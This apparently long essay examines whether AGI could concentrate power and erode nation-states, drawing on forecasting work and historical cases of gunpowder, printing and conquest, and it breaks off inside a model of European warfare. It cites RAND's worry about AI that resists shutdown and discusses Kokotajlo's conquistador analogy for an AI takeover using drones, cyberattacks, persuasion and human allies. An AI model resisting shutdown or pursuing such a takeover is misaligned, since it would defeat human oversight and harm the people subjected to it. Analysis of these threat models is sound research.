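# Power Vacuums and the Erosion of the Nation-State under Rapid Technological Advance

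## The argument and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research. Philosophers, economists and defence analysts have argued that such systems, if built, could speed up science and technology so much that power gathers in very few hands and most national governments can no longer govern. Much of this argument depends on assumptions about machines that do not yet exist, but parts of it rest on trends already being measured and on claims about war, wealth and government that can be tested against history.

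The argument concerns the erosion of the nation-state, a state that claims final authority over a territory and its people on the basis of a shared national identity. France and Japan are nation-states, but the Habsburg empire was not, because it ruled many peoples in the name of a dynasty.

### What a state can lose

The usual starting point is the definition of the state that the German sociologist Max Weber gave in a 1919 lecture: the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. This sets two conditions, either of which a government can stop meeting first: it must prevail over armed rivals, and enough people must accept its right to do so.

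The political scientist Stephen Krasner further divided sovereignty into four kinds. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty, named after the peace of 1648, is freedom from outside authority over a country's internal arrangements. Domestic sovereignty is the ability to control what happens inside the borders, and interdependence sovereignty is the ability to regulate what crosses them, from goods and migrants to information. One kind often exists without another. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations through years in which no government controlled the country, while Taiwan has an effective government that few other states recognise.

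A state is fully sovereign when other states recognise its final authority over a territory and it can exercise that authority in practice. The argument about AGI mostly concerns the second condition. A government could keep its embassies and recognised borders while its defence and half its economy depended on models that a foreign company could switch off.

Krasner also holds that states have never been as sovereign as people suppose, and that rulers have long broken the norms of sovereignty while professing them. *Rethinking the Sovereign State Model* describes the Westphalian model as the benchmark for observers who claim that sovereignty is eroding. Anyone who measures today's governments against it will find erosion everywhere, with or without AI. The fairer comparison is with the control governments actually had a decade or two ago.

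State capacity, the measurable part of the argument, is a government's ability to tax, enforce law, defend itself and deliver services. A power vacuum is a territory or function over which established authority has collapsed and no successor has taken hold. If a private firm takes over drug testing the day the public regulator gives up, power has moved, but there is no vacuum because a successor has taken hold.

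### The five steps

Nobody owns a canonical version of the argument. Put together from its main sources, it runs like this:

1. AGI automates research.
2. Decades of scientific and technological progress are compressed into years.
3. The gains go first to whoever controls the models and the computing power that runs them.
4. Other states lose relative power abroad, and governments lose the foundations of their authority at home.
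5. Old authority fails before new authority forms.

The fullest case for the first two steps is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so together these trends support roughly 25 times as many "AI researchers" each year. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but it accounts for most of the increase once AI effort equals human effort. If each starts at one unit and AI effort grows only fivefold a year (the paper's conservative case), after twelve months humans contribute 1.04 units and AI systems 5.

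The paper's estimate of the speed-up accounts for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made, and researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With both included, research effort must rise about 600-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade, which is close to one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative case, research effort rises ten-million-fold. To illustrate the pace, the paper describes the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of a bomb.

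*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* hedges these claims. It says AI will likely match human researchers within two decades, and gives a roughly even chance that AI improving its own software would set off accelerating progress. It considers a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not" if nobody agrees to slow down.

The inputs to this calculation are measured, but the conversion of computing power into researchers is not. A ten-million-fold rise is far more than enough if thinking can replace experiments, but in a field that must wait for a drug trial or a test flight, extra thinking helps only with designing the trial. The paper replies that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could raise the average enough on their own. That may be right, but it is a problem for the later steps, because a century of progress made up largely of theorems and software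 would not obviously lead to more ships or factories. Step 2 could therefore be met by the paper's own measure and still leave the balance of power roughly where it was.

Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined power of the chips that train and run AI models) at about 75 per cent in May 2025, and China's at 15. Step 3 is the conjecture that a lead of this sort lasts and grows. It would grow if progress speeds up further progress, because under accelerating growth even a small head start becomes an ever larger proportional gap. Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others by trade, copying or theft, can work against this. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states are betting that wide use will matter as much as invention. Segal doubts that this will succeed if frontier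 models continue to need colossal amounts of energy and capital, though he also says that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field, is "not a given".

Step 4 contains two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that power abroad is relative, so a country can grow richer every year and still become helpless against a rival that grows much faster. The second is that governments depend at home on things AGI could remove. Even dictators need a coalition of supporters to administer the state and put down revolts, and automated armies and offices might end that need. A government that loses its old sources of support may therefore keep its power. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues nearly the reverse, that AI spreads through private life faster than through governments bound by law and procedure,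 which leaves liberal states weaker relative to their own societies.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, names four distinctive features of AI that may explain why it would have this effect when earlier machines did not: it automates cognitive tasks, scales globally, serves as a general-purpose technology and matters to national security. He draws no single forecast from these features, and allows that the result could be a superabundant world with more human freedom than ever before.

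Step 5 is a claim about timing, and it has the least support. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that people should by default expect institutional change as large as the technological change. Even if he is right, that change could come promptly, piecemeal, or under the old names. A vacuum opens only if the old arrangements fail before new ones are in place, and the literature mostly assumes they will because governments are generally slow.

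Only steps 1 and 3 have a substantial empirical part today. Steps 2, 4 and 5 are conjecture, though some parts are better supported than others. Each step depends on the one before it, so the argument fails if any step fails. The uncertainty also compounds across the steps. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding given the previous ones, all five would hold about one time in three.

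States may be at risk even if there is no compressed century. The third part of Hammond's Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a scenario in which American government breaks down without a sudden leap to superintelligence. Regulators, courts and tax collectors are overwhelmed by the mid-2030s, before general-purpose robots arrive and physical production takes off. The scenario assumes only that AI is cheap and widespread and that officials are slow.

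### From one winner to many weak governments

The earliest of these texts were about who might gain power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. The agency might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. One route he gave was a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, which whoever held it could use to stop others from catching up.

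Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the level required depends on the era, since what would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. A state that could ruin every rival but would itself be ruined in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Power concentration is a looser term for something more common, in which one state, company or small group gains increasing control over others' fates.

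In 2023 the discussion widened from the winner to include everyone else. Hammond's essays appeared that August and September. The same autumn Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* that AI and synthetic biology would strain the bargain by which citizens give the state its powers in return for security. In November, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) sketched four futures in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The futures differed in who controlled AI: American companies, the American government, China after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and firms.

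These first statements were written within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and some of their claims have held up better than others. Pavel and colleagues described computing power as widely available to large and small companies, and concluded that AI lacked the chokepoints that make nuclear technology controllable. Segal's figures on who holds the chips are hard to reconcile with that account. Pavel and colleagues also observed that governments would keep trying to catch up with private developers, and that has held up better.

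By 2025 the subject had reached the United States Senate. In testimony that March, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented a list that he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had published in February:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive capability, such as a first cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
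- **Systemic shifts.** Wide adoption might change what wins wars, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who search, or mass over precision, and so alter the global balance.
- **Empowered nonexperts.** A "malicious mentor" might take unskilled people through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as a player on the world stage, possibly one that resists being turned off.
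- **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself bring on a war, since governments will act on what they believe a rival is about to gain, correct or not.

Wonder weapons are a military version of Bostrom's worry. On systemic shifts, Mitre leans the other way, citing the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If that holds for AGI, step 3 is doubtful. None of the five problems deals directly with a government's control over its own citizens. The empowered nonexpert comes closest, as a threat to Weber's monopoly on force. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since run hundreds of simulations of the aftermath, and RAND researchers have drawn up eight scenarios of a world with AGI. This work is good evidence that serious people are worried, but it doesn't indicate how likely any of these outcomes is.

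### Concentration and fragmentation

Put these texts side by side and they seem to contradict each other. In some, one actor ends up with nearly everything; in others authority crumbles and nobody is in charge. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, treat the two as twin dangers. They borrow the idea of a narrow corridor from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for whom liberty survives only while state and society stay roughly in balance. AGI could push a country out on one side, into a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone, or out on the other, into an "absent Leviathan" whose legitimacy drains away as private actors gain AGI of their own. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state.)

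Whether power concentrates or spreads depends heavily on how quickly the best AI capabilities become cheap. Power concentrates if only a few actors can afford them, but if everyone has them a year later, governments face millions of newly capable citizens, firms and criminals. Current trends point both ways, because the most capable models are getting harder to build while older capabilities are getting much cheaper to use. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, a leading system of late 2022, fell about 500-fold in under three years.

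Both outcomes could therefore arrive together, at different levels. Two or three states or companies might pull ahead of the rest of the world during the same years in which ordinary governments lose control of tax, courts and policing. One outcome might also cause the other. Hammond expects governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty to be tempted into a totalitarian clampdown, in which case fear of fragmentation would produce despotism. Bostrom noted in 2005 that a catastrophe could build support for a single world authority, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of world wars. Countries may also diverge. In Hammond's scenario, by the 2040s some are police states or monarchies, some have failed, and some are open societies with capable digital governments. The strong states then use AI to conquer their failed neighbours, so fragmentation leads to concentration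 again.

Because the theory predicts both more central power and less, almost any event can be counted as confirming it. A testable forecast has to be specific about whose power will change, and over what. If power is concentrating among states, the gap between the leading states and the rest in computing power, output or weapons should widen. If power is fragmenting within a state, more taxes should go uncollected and more laws unenforced. If the gap between states narrows as the technology spreads, the first forecast is wrong, even if some governments are struggling at home.

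## How technology shaped the size and strength of states

Governments have lost power to technological change before, and historians have argued since the 1950s about how it happens. In the standard account, a new technology changes the cost of fighting, collecting taxes or sending orders over a distance. The new cost determines how large a political unit must be to defend itself. Rulers of smaller units must find more people or money, and stronger neighbours absorb those who fail.

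Suppose a ruler needs a fortress and garrison costing 100,000 coins a year and can collect one coin a year from each subject. The smallest viable state then has 100,000 people. If new artillery raises the cost to a million coins a year, the ruler can expand the state to a million people, collect ten coins from each existing subject, or share the cost with neighbours in a league. European rulers tried all three, and much of the scholarly dispute is about why some worked better than others.

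### Gunpowder and the price of war

Cannon spread through Europe after 1400, and medieval fortresses that had once held out for a year could now fall within hours. Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a system of earthen bulwarks faced with brick that could withstand cannon fire. These works were enormously expensive, and there were so many that an army that won a battle still had to take the country one siege at a time. Firearms also required drill, so governments began to keep soldiers in garrisons and train them continuously. After 1650 the naval powers kept permanent fleets as well.

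The historian Michael Roberts called these changes the "military revolution" in the 1950s. He focused on infantry tactics, above all the drilled formations of Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden. Geoffrey Parker later shifted the emphasis to siege artillery and the new fortresses. Some historians date the revolution's start to the Hundred Years War, and others place the decisive change after 1660, with the flintlock musket, so it could have lasted nearly four centuries.

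Historians dispute the dates but agree that war became more expensive. Bernardino de Mendoza, a sixteenth-century Spanish soldier and diplomat, wrote that victory would go to "whoever possesses the last escudo". Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, report that armies and navies regularly took 80 per cent or more of government spending. The combined annual revenue of the major European powers rose from 214 tons of silver in 1500 to about 4,400 tons around 1780. In England, the average tax bill rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5.

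The sociologist Charles Tilly turned this history into a theory of the state. His essay on war-making and state-making argues that rulers who pursued war had to extract resources from the people they controlled and encourage the merchants and financiers who could lend to them. The tax offices, courts and supply departments they built to do this became the national state, a result few of them intended or foresaw. Imposing the state on its subjects took "centuries of ruthless effort", according to Tilly's 1975 volume, *The Formation of National States in Western Europe*, as quoted in First Things' *State-formation*.

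The same volume is the source of the often-repeated statistic that Europe had some 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The 1900 figure is fairly solid, but the 1500 figure depends on what counts as a state. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Emergence of European States* (2018) gives a range of 80 to 500 for 1490, and about 30 states in 1890. Germany alone had 69 free cities, along with many bishoprics, duchies and principalities whose rulers could seldom use force far from their own capitals. Tilly later used a figure of a little over 200. The number of states therefore fell by a factor of between three and twenty, and 500 is best read as the top of the range.

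Poland shows what could happen to a country that did not adapt. Its revenue fell from half of England's in 1500 to about 5 per cent of England's by 1780. Reforms failed because the assembly of nobles could act only by unanimous consent. By 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided up the whole country.

### Did money win wars?

Tilly's argument that war makes states does not explain why Europe lacked strong central governments before 1500. Europeans had already been fighting almost constantly, in the Hundred Years War and in conflicts between Italian cities.

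Gennaioli and Voth explain the delay with a model of two rulers. Each decides how much to spend on centralising tax collection, which means buying off or fighting the local nobles who would otherwise keep the money. The two may then go to war, and the winner takes the loser's revenue. In simplified form, the first ruler's chance of winning is

R₁^λ / (R₁^λ + R₂^λ)

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rulers' revenues and λ (lambda) measures how much money matters in war. If λ is zero, each side has an even chance however rich it is. If λ is one, a ruler with twice the revenue wins two times in three.

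When λ is low, meaning that money has little effect on who wins a war, the threat of war discourages state-building. A ruler who raises a large revenue gives poorer neighbours a good reason to attack without gaining much ability to defend against them. When λ is high, the richer ruler is more likely to be the attacker, and building a tax system is worthwhile, especially in countries that are already fairly united. A ruler facing powerful provincial nobles would have to spend a great deal to centralise and would still probably lose, so it is rational to give up. The model therefore predicts that expensive warfare strengthens some states and weakens others, whereas simpler versions of the theory predict that war strengthens them all.

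To test this, Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800 and compared the two sides' revenues. Before 1650 the richer power won less than half the time, and a bigger revenue advantage did not help. After 1650 richer powers won consistently more often, and their chance of victory rose with the size of the gap. The pattern in taxation also fits the model. Gennaioli and Voth classified states as cohesive or fragmented based on their area, their ethnic or linguistic diversity, and the number of separate states on their territory in 1300. After 1650, tax pressure fell from one half-century to the next in about a third of cases among fragmented states and an eighth among cohesive ones.

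The statistical evidence is weaker than the historical narrative. The regression for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles. It estimates the effect of money at 0.45, against 0.62 for the later period, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of either estimate. The later estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is fair to conclude that money helped win battles after 1650, but much less certain that it had not helped before. The tax results come from just 53 observations, each covering one country in one half-century. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not identifying the causal effect of military technology.

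### Why small states lasted so long

A more basic objection is that small states survived longer than the theory predicts. Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, mapped every European state he could identify between 1100 and 1790. He counted a unit as a state if it could tax, had its own executive and was not under foreign military occupation. This definition includes hundreds of small principalities, free cities and abbeys that most historical atlases leave out.

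The average area of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, but a few very large states account for the increase. The median fell from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, smaller than modern Malta. Smaller states were also more likely to survive. Among states that had already lasted a century, those at the 75th percentile of size were about a third less likely to survive the next period than those at the 25th. Abramson found no sign that this relationship changed during the military revolution.

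Abramson argues that small states survived because money could buy soldiers. Before the mass armies of the French Revolution, a rich city could hire a mercenary captain and his men for a season and buy the same guns as a king. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60 per cent more revenue than France and more than double that of England or Spain. In the terms of the fortress example, city governments met the higher cost by collecting more coins from each person. Small states therefore multiplied in the wealthy belt from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, while large ones formed in the poorer, more rural lands around it. To check that towns were causing fragmentation and not the reverse, Abramson used climate changes that made some areas better at growing cereals, and so at feeding towns, for reasons unrelated to politics.

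This is strong evidence against the claim that cannon made small states unviable, but weaker evidence against Tilly's wider theory, because Abramson's method gives an abbey the same weight as France. By 1790 a handful of large monarchies ruled most Europeans and did most of the serious fighting, so a measure weighted by population would show more consolidation than the median does. The dispute is still open. Other political scientists have since matched records of borders and wars from 1490 to 1790 and concluded that warfare drove the territorial growth of states.

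Abramson's result also moves the decline of small states to a later date. Most of Germany's small states lost their independence when Napoleon reorganised the country after 1803. Most of the rest, along with Italy's, lost theirs when Prussia unified Germany and Piedmont unified Italy between 1859 and 1871. If gunpowder caused their disappearance, it took about four hundred years, and by then mass armies and railways had changed warfare again.

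Leagues were the other way for small units to survive, and some raised large armies. In 1385 the Swabian League, an alliance of south German towns, fielded more than 12,000 infantry. Three years later the lords it was fighting defeated it at Döffingen with a smaller force, partly because some forty commissioners, each representing a city, had to approve the league's manoeuvres. The Hanseatic League, the trading alliance of north German and Baltic towns, could not force all its members to join its war against Denmark in 1360. It could do no more than expel a town that refused to pay its share.

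Hendrik Spruyt made this weakness central to *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). In his account, the revival of trade after 1000 created rich townspeople across Europe, who made different political bargains in different places. In France they allied with the king, in Germany they formed leagues, and in Italy they governed city-states. Territorial states eventually did best because they had a single final authority. A king could standardise coinage and weights, stop one town from free-riding on another, and sign a treaty that bound all his subjects. Other rulers preferred to deal with governments that could keep their promises, so leagues lost their place in diplomacy as well as in war. The political science blog Duck of Minerva similarly replies to Tilly that, outside England and perhaps France, the difficulty of coordinating allies mattered far more than any leader's ability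 to coerce.

Spruyt's argument explains the failure of the leagues better than that of the city-states. Venice also had a single final authority, and it lasted until a French army arrived in 1797. His argument still shows that the cost of weapons cannot fully explain which kinds of state survived, since the Swabian towns could afford an army but disagreed about how to use it.

### Horses, iron and grain

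Early modern Europe is only one case, and an unusual one. Around 1500 it had at least 200 independent states, while a single government ruled China. Peter Turchin, who works on mathematical models of history, has tried to test the link between weapons and states over a much longer period.

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates the history of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a grid. Every farming square starts as its own small community. Communities can acquire institutions that hold large groups together, such as bureaucracies or shared religions. These institutions take resources to maintain, and communities tend to lose them unless war is intense enough to eliminate rivals that lack them. Chariots and cavalry spread from the Eurasian steppe and make war more intense wherever they arrive, while mountains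 make a community easier to defend.

The model's simulated map explained 65 per cent of the variation in where large states had actually arisen. Without the spread of military technology, the model explained only 16 per cent. The first result is impressive for such a simple model, but trade, ideas and migrants often moved along the same routes as cavalry and could account for part of the match.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) later tested 17 possible causes of larger and more complex societies, including irrigation, trade, class conflict, religion and war. It used Seshat, a database of 373 past societies in 35 regions from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE, and tried more than 100,000 combinations of causes to see whether conditions in one century predicted a society's size and organisation in the next. The joint spread of iron and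 cavalry was the strongest predictor. Other military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since farming was adopted also had consistent effects, but the other candidates did not.

Grain was one of the failed candidates, which contradicts the best-known rival theory of how the first states arose. In *The Origin of the State* (2022), the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue that farming produced states only where the crops were easy to tax. Wheat, barley and rice ripen at a predictable time, and farmers must harvest them quickly and store them, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Farmers can leave cassava or yams in the ground until they need them, and some of these crops rot soon after harvest. To separate cause from effect, the economists compared societies around the world using the yields that local land would give for each type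 of crop. Political hierarchy was associated with cereal farming and did not depend on how productive the land was.

Turchin and colleagues found the opposite, that productivity mattered and grain did not. But the two studies measure different things. Turchin's team recorded grain as a simple yes or no, and that answer rarely changes within a region over thousands of years, so a study of change over time has little variation to work with. Easily seized crops may well explain why some places had rulers and others had none, even if they explain little about why an existing kingdom became an empire. The economists' theory also implies that the technology behind a state need not be a weapon. In the fortress example, easily taxed crops raise the number of coins a ruler can collect from each subject.

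Large states might also develop better weapons because they have more money to spend on them. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, in *Rise of the War Machines*, found that a state's population, territory and quality of government had no major effect on its military technology. World population, connections between regions and earlier advances such as ironworking and horse riding predicted it much better. This makes it more plausible that the weapons came first, but the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and comparative work on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity. Six of them use the Seshat database, so an error in it could affect all six.

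### The printing press

Printing damaged one kind of authority and later strengthened another. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the early 1450s, and by 1500 more than 200 European towns had presses. The Catholic Church had faced serious critics before printing, including the Bohemian preacher Jan Hus, whom a church council had burned in 1415. His followers held out in Bohemia, but his movement never took over the rest of Europe. When Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences in 1517, printers reproduced his pamphlets faster than the Church could suppress them.

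In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin found that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Since richer and more literate cities might have attracted both printers and reformers, he used each city's distance from Mainz to isolate the effect of the press. This method helps but is not conclusive, because distance from Mainz is also related to distance from Luther's Wittenberg and from the loosely governed lands of the Holy Roman Empire.

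Within twenty years of Luther's Ninety-five Theses (1517), Henry VIII had made himself head of the Church in England, and several German and Scandinavian rulers had broken with Rome. Princes took over church property, courts and appointments. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 allowed each German prince to choose between Lutheranism and Catholicism for his territory. Rulers also used printing to issue laws and proclamations, and they controlled it by licensing printers and censoring books. Over a much longer period, cheap print in everyday languages gave people who would never meet a common language and common news. Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that national identity grew out of this.

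The speed of recovery depended on whether someone was ready to take over. In England, a king with working courts and a treasury absorbed the Church's powers within a few years, although the country's religious conflicts continued for generations. In Germany, where the emperor and the princes disputed who had final authority, the settlement of 1555 broke down in the Thirty Years War, which killed millions before it ended in 1648.

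Early modern rulers governed largely through nobles and town councils, and had to bargain with them. *From universal Christianity to the sovereign western state* explains that scholars from Weber to Tilly had instead pictured a coercive, tax-collecting state that subdued reluctant elites and took over the Church's role as the source of civil order. Historians have since abandoned much of that picture. Printing also continued to help rulers' opponents, as the pamphlets of the English Civil War and the French Revolution showed.

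### How much technology explains

Critics could object that these arguments are technological determinism, the idea that a technology by itself determines the form a society takes. The objection is fair for some versions, such as the economic historian Richard Bean's argument that powerful siege artillery raised the fixed cost of defence until local rule became untenable and only large states could survive. Abramson's maps are difficult to reconcile with Bean's argument.

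The same technology also had different effects in different places. England and Poland both faced gunpowder armies, but England became a great power and Poland disappeared as a state. The Ottoman and Ming empires had guns but did not develop centralised taxation. Gennaioli and Voth attribute this partly to the nomads on their borders, against whom guns were much less effective. Wars in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries mostly did not produce strong states. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* collects the explanations scholars have offered: war builds states only where the government is already fairly capable, where people live densely enough that losing land does serious harm, where society is cohesive, or where money decides the outcome.

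Political institutions also mattered, but which type worked best depended on the economy. Karaman and Pamuk (2013) compiled tax revenues for 12 European states between 1500 and 1800 and found that war contributed more to state-building under representative governments if the economy was urban, and under authoritarian governments if it was rural. Merchants in a parliament could agree to tax themselves to fund a navy, whereas raising the money in a country of landlords and peasants took a strong monarch.

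Political decay can also happen without any new weapon. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* points to many societies that shrank because they never developed institutions able to control a larger area, or because they failed to adapt to changing conditions. Societies have gained complexity more often than they have lost it, but both have happened repeatedly.

New weapons made war far more expensive in early modern Europe, and the spread of cavalry and iron probably helped create large states across the Old World. There is reasonable evidence that the rising cost of war widened the gap between cohesive and divided powers after 1650, but little evidence that it determined which small states survived before 1790. How a government responded depended mostly on whether it could get its elites to pay.

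The nation-state therefore seems less permanent than is often assumed. It developed alongside weapons that only a large treasury could afford, wealth that officials could find and tax, and printing that gave millions of people a common language. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, by contrast, when money matters little in war, poorer rulers attack richer ones and territory breaks into smaller pieces. A technology that made effective weapons cheap would make such fragmentation more likely.

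Past changes of this kind were very slow. Cannon were in wide use by the fifteenth century, but the richer side did not consistently win battles until after 1650, and Europe remained divided into many small states until Napoleon. The Reformation moved faster, yet more than a century passed between Luther's protest and the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Turchin's studies of social complexity use hundred-year intervals, so they cannot show whether any changes happened faster than that.

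Much of this delay arose because rulers had to train officials, survey land and overcome nobles who did not want to pay taxes. Faster scientific research would not obviously shorten any of that work, although a ruler who had already done it at home could move quickly elsewhere. After Prussia seized Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials, suppressed the provincial assembly and more than doubled the revenue. A technological change over ten years would give most governments far less time to adapt than Europe's rulers had, and would favour the few whose administrations could already use it.

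## When a technological lead became domination and when it did not

Better technology has sometimes let a small power subdue a much larger one, but at other times it has brought very little control. Writers on AGI often cite four cases: the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century, the wider European empires, Britain's industrial lead over China, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The cases differ in how large the lead was, how long it lasted, what the leader needed besides technology, and how others caught up.

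### The conquistadors

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed three conquests as precedents for a takeover by an AI system. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Kokotajlo was answering researchers who thought that anyone trying to take over the world would have to be stronger than everyone else combined, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. The conquistadors started with a tiny share of the world's resources and got little help from home. They had better weapons than their opponents but were far from invincible, so he also credits their strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

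Kokotajlo infers that an AI system would not need miraculous weapons either. Better software for drones, cyberattacks and persuasion might be enough, provided the system could find human allies to fight those who resisted.

Small European forces defeated or held off far larger ones in Peru and Malacca. According to Hoffman's 2015 economic history, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Pizarro had 167 men when he surprised an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and took the emperor Atahualpa hostage. Four years later, 190 Spaniards with some native allies held Cuzco for a year against an Inca army of more than 100,000. The Spaniards' main advantages were swords, lances, horses and discipline. The Portuguese took Malacca, a port commanding the route to China, though outnumbered nearly twenty to one, and then built a fortress that ships could resupply during a siege.

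The usual objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, at the end of 1520, a few months before Cortés captured it, and killed the king. Kokotajlo's critics argued that an epidemic on this scale wrecks the chain of command as well as shrinking the army. He replied that disease didn't help the Portuguese in Asia, and that the Spaniards would have faced enormous odds even if disease had cut their opponents' strength by 90 per cent. For a while he limited his conclusion to periods of chaos, but he dropped that limit after reading more history.

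Hoffman's evidence mostly supports Kokotajlo on this point. Smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to force him into a three-month siege. It had probably not reached the Incas before Pizarro arrived, though he was lucky to find them at the end of a civil war. Hoffman also attributes much of the later fall in population to the conquest itself, which drove people from their homes and into forced labour.

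Local allies are a bigger problem for the precedent. In the final campaign against Tenochtitlan, the 904 Europeans were only about 1 per cent of the army, fighting alongside some 75,000 Native Americans. Hoffman treats these allies as evidence of how much technology mattered. They could not beat the Aztecs by themselves, and they joined Cortés because his horsemen and thirteen armed boats could open gaps for their larger force to exploit. This explains well why they joined, but Cortés still depended on a large population that already wanted to be rid of the Aztecs. Comparing 904 men with an entire empire therefore greatly overstates what a small force can do.

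Albuquerque's conquests were narrower. He could tax shipping but did not rule India, so he is a precedent for seizing a chokepoint. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* denies that Europeans had any general military superiority in the early modern period. In his account, disease helped them in the Americas, and they dominated Asian seas largely because the major land powers there had little interest in naval war. A Times Higher Education review of the book adds that European trading rights in Asia and Africa largely depended on the goodwill of powers such as the Mughal and Chinese empires.

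The Aztecs had two years to adapt to horses and steel, which was not enough. Peoples who survived the first encounter did better. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback and drove the Spanish out of much of their territory after 1598. Nomads on the North American plains, who had no single ruler to capture, adopted European weapons and fought on into the nineteenth century. Centralised empires were easier to take over because the Spaniards could seize the ruler and keep collecting his tribute.

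### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman opens his book with the historian David Fieldhouse's figures that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Fieldhouse gave no source, so Hoffman recalculated them. He got 36 to 51 per cent for 1800, depending on how much of their claimed territory in the Americas and Siberia Europeans actually held, and 83.0 to 84.4 per cent for 1914. The totals leave out Antarctica but include former colonies and Europe, which accounts for about 8 per cent. The independent republics of the Americas covered more than a fifth of the world's land in 1914, so Europeans governed closer to 60 per cent that year.

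Even by the lower figure, Europeans had gained a lot of territory by 1800, when industrialisation had scarcely begun in Britain. Kokotajlo's second lesson from this is that a permanent shift in power could come before any jump in economic growth, so anyone waiting for the growth statistics would notice it too late. World output did not visibly accelerate until the nineteenth century, by which time Europeans already dominated the Americas and the oceans.

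Gunpowder weapons originated in China, so Hoffman asks why Europeans came to lead in them. Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, the article that introduced his model, describes European warfare as a winner-take-all tournament. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which might be land, money or glory. Each pays a fixed cost b to have an army and a tax system at all, and then chooses an amount of military effort, z. The first ruler's chance of winning is

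z₁ / (z₁ + z₂)

This is Gennaioli and Voth's formula with λ set to one and effort in place of revenue. Each unit of effort costs the ruler c, which is low where people will pay taxes without revolting. The first ruler's expected gain is then

P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If each ruler chooses the effort that is best for them, total effort is P / (c₁ + c₂), which doubles if the prize doubles or if both rulers' costs halve. If their costs are equal, each expects to gain P/4 − b, so both will fight if the prize is more than four times the fixed cost. If one ruler's costs are three times the other's, the weaker ruler expects only P/16 − b and will stay out unless the prize is more than sixteen times the fixed cost. Mismatched rivals therefore tend not to fight, so neither learns much about fighting.

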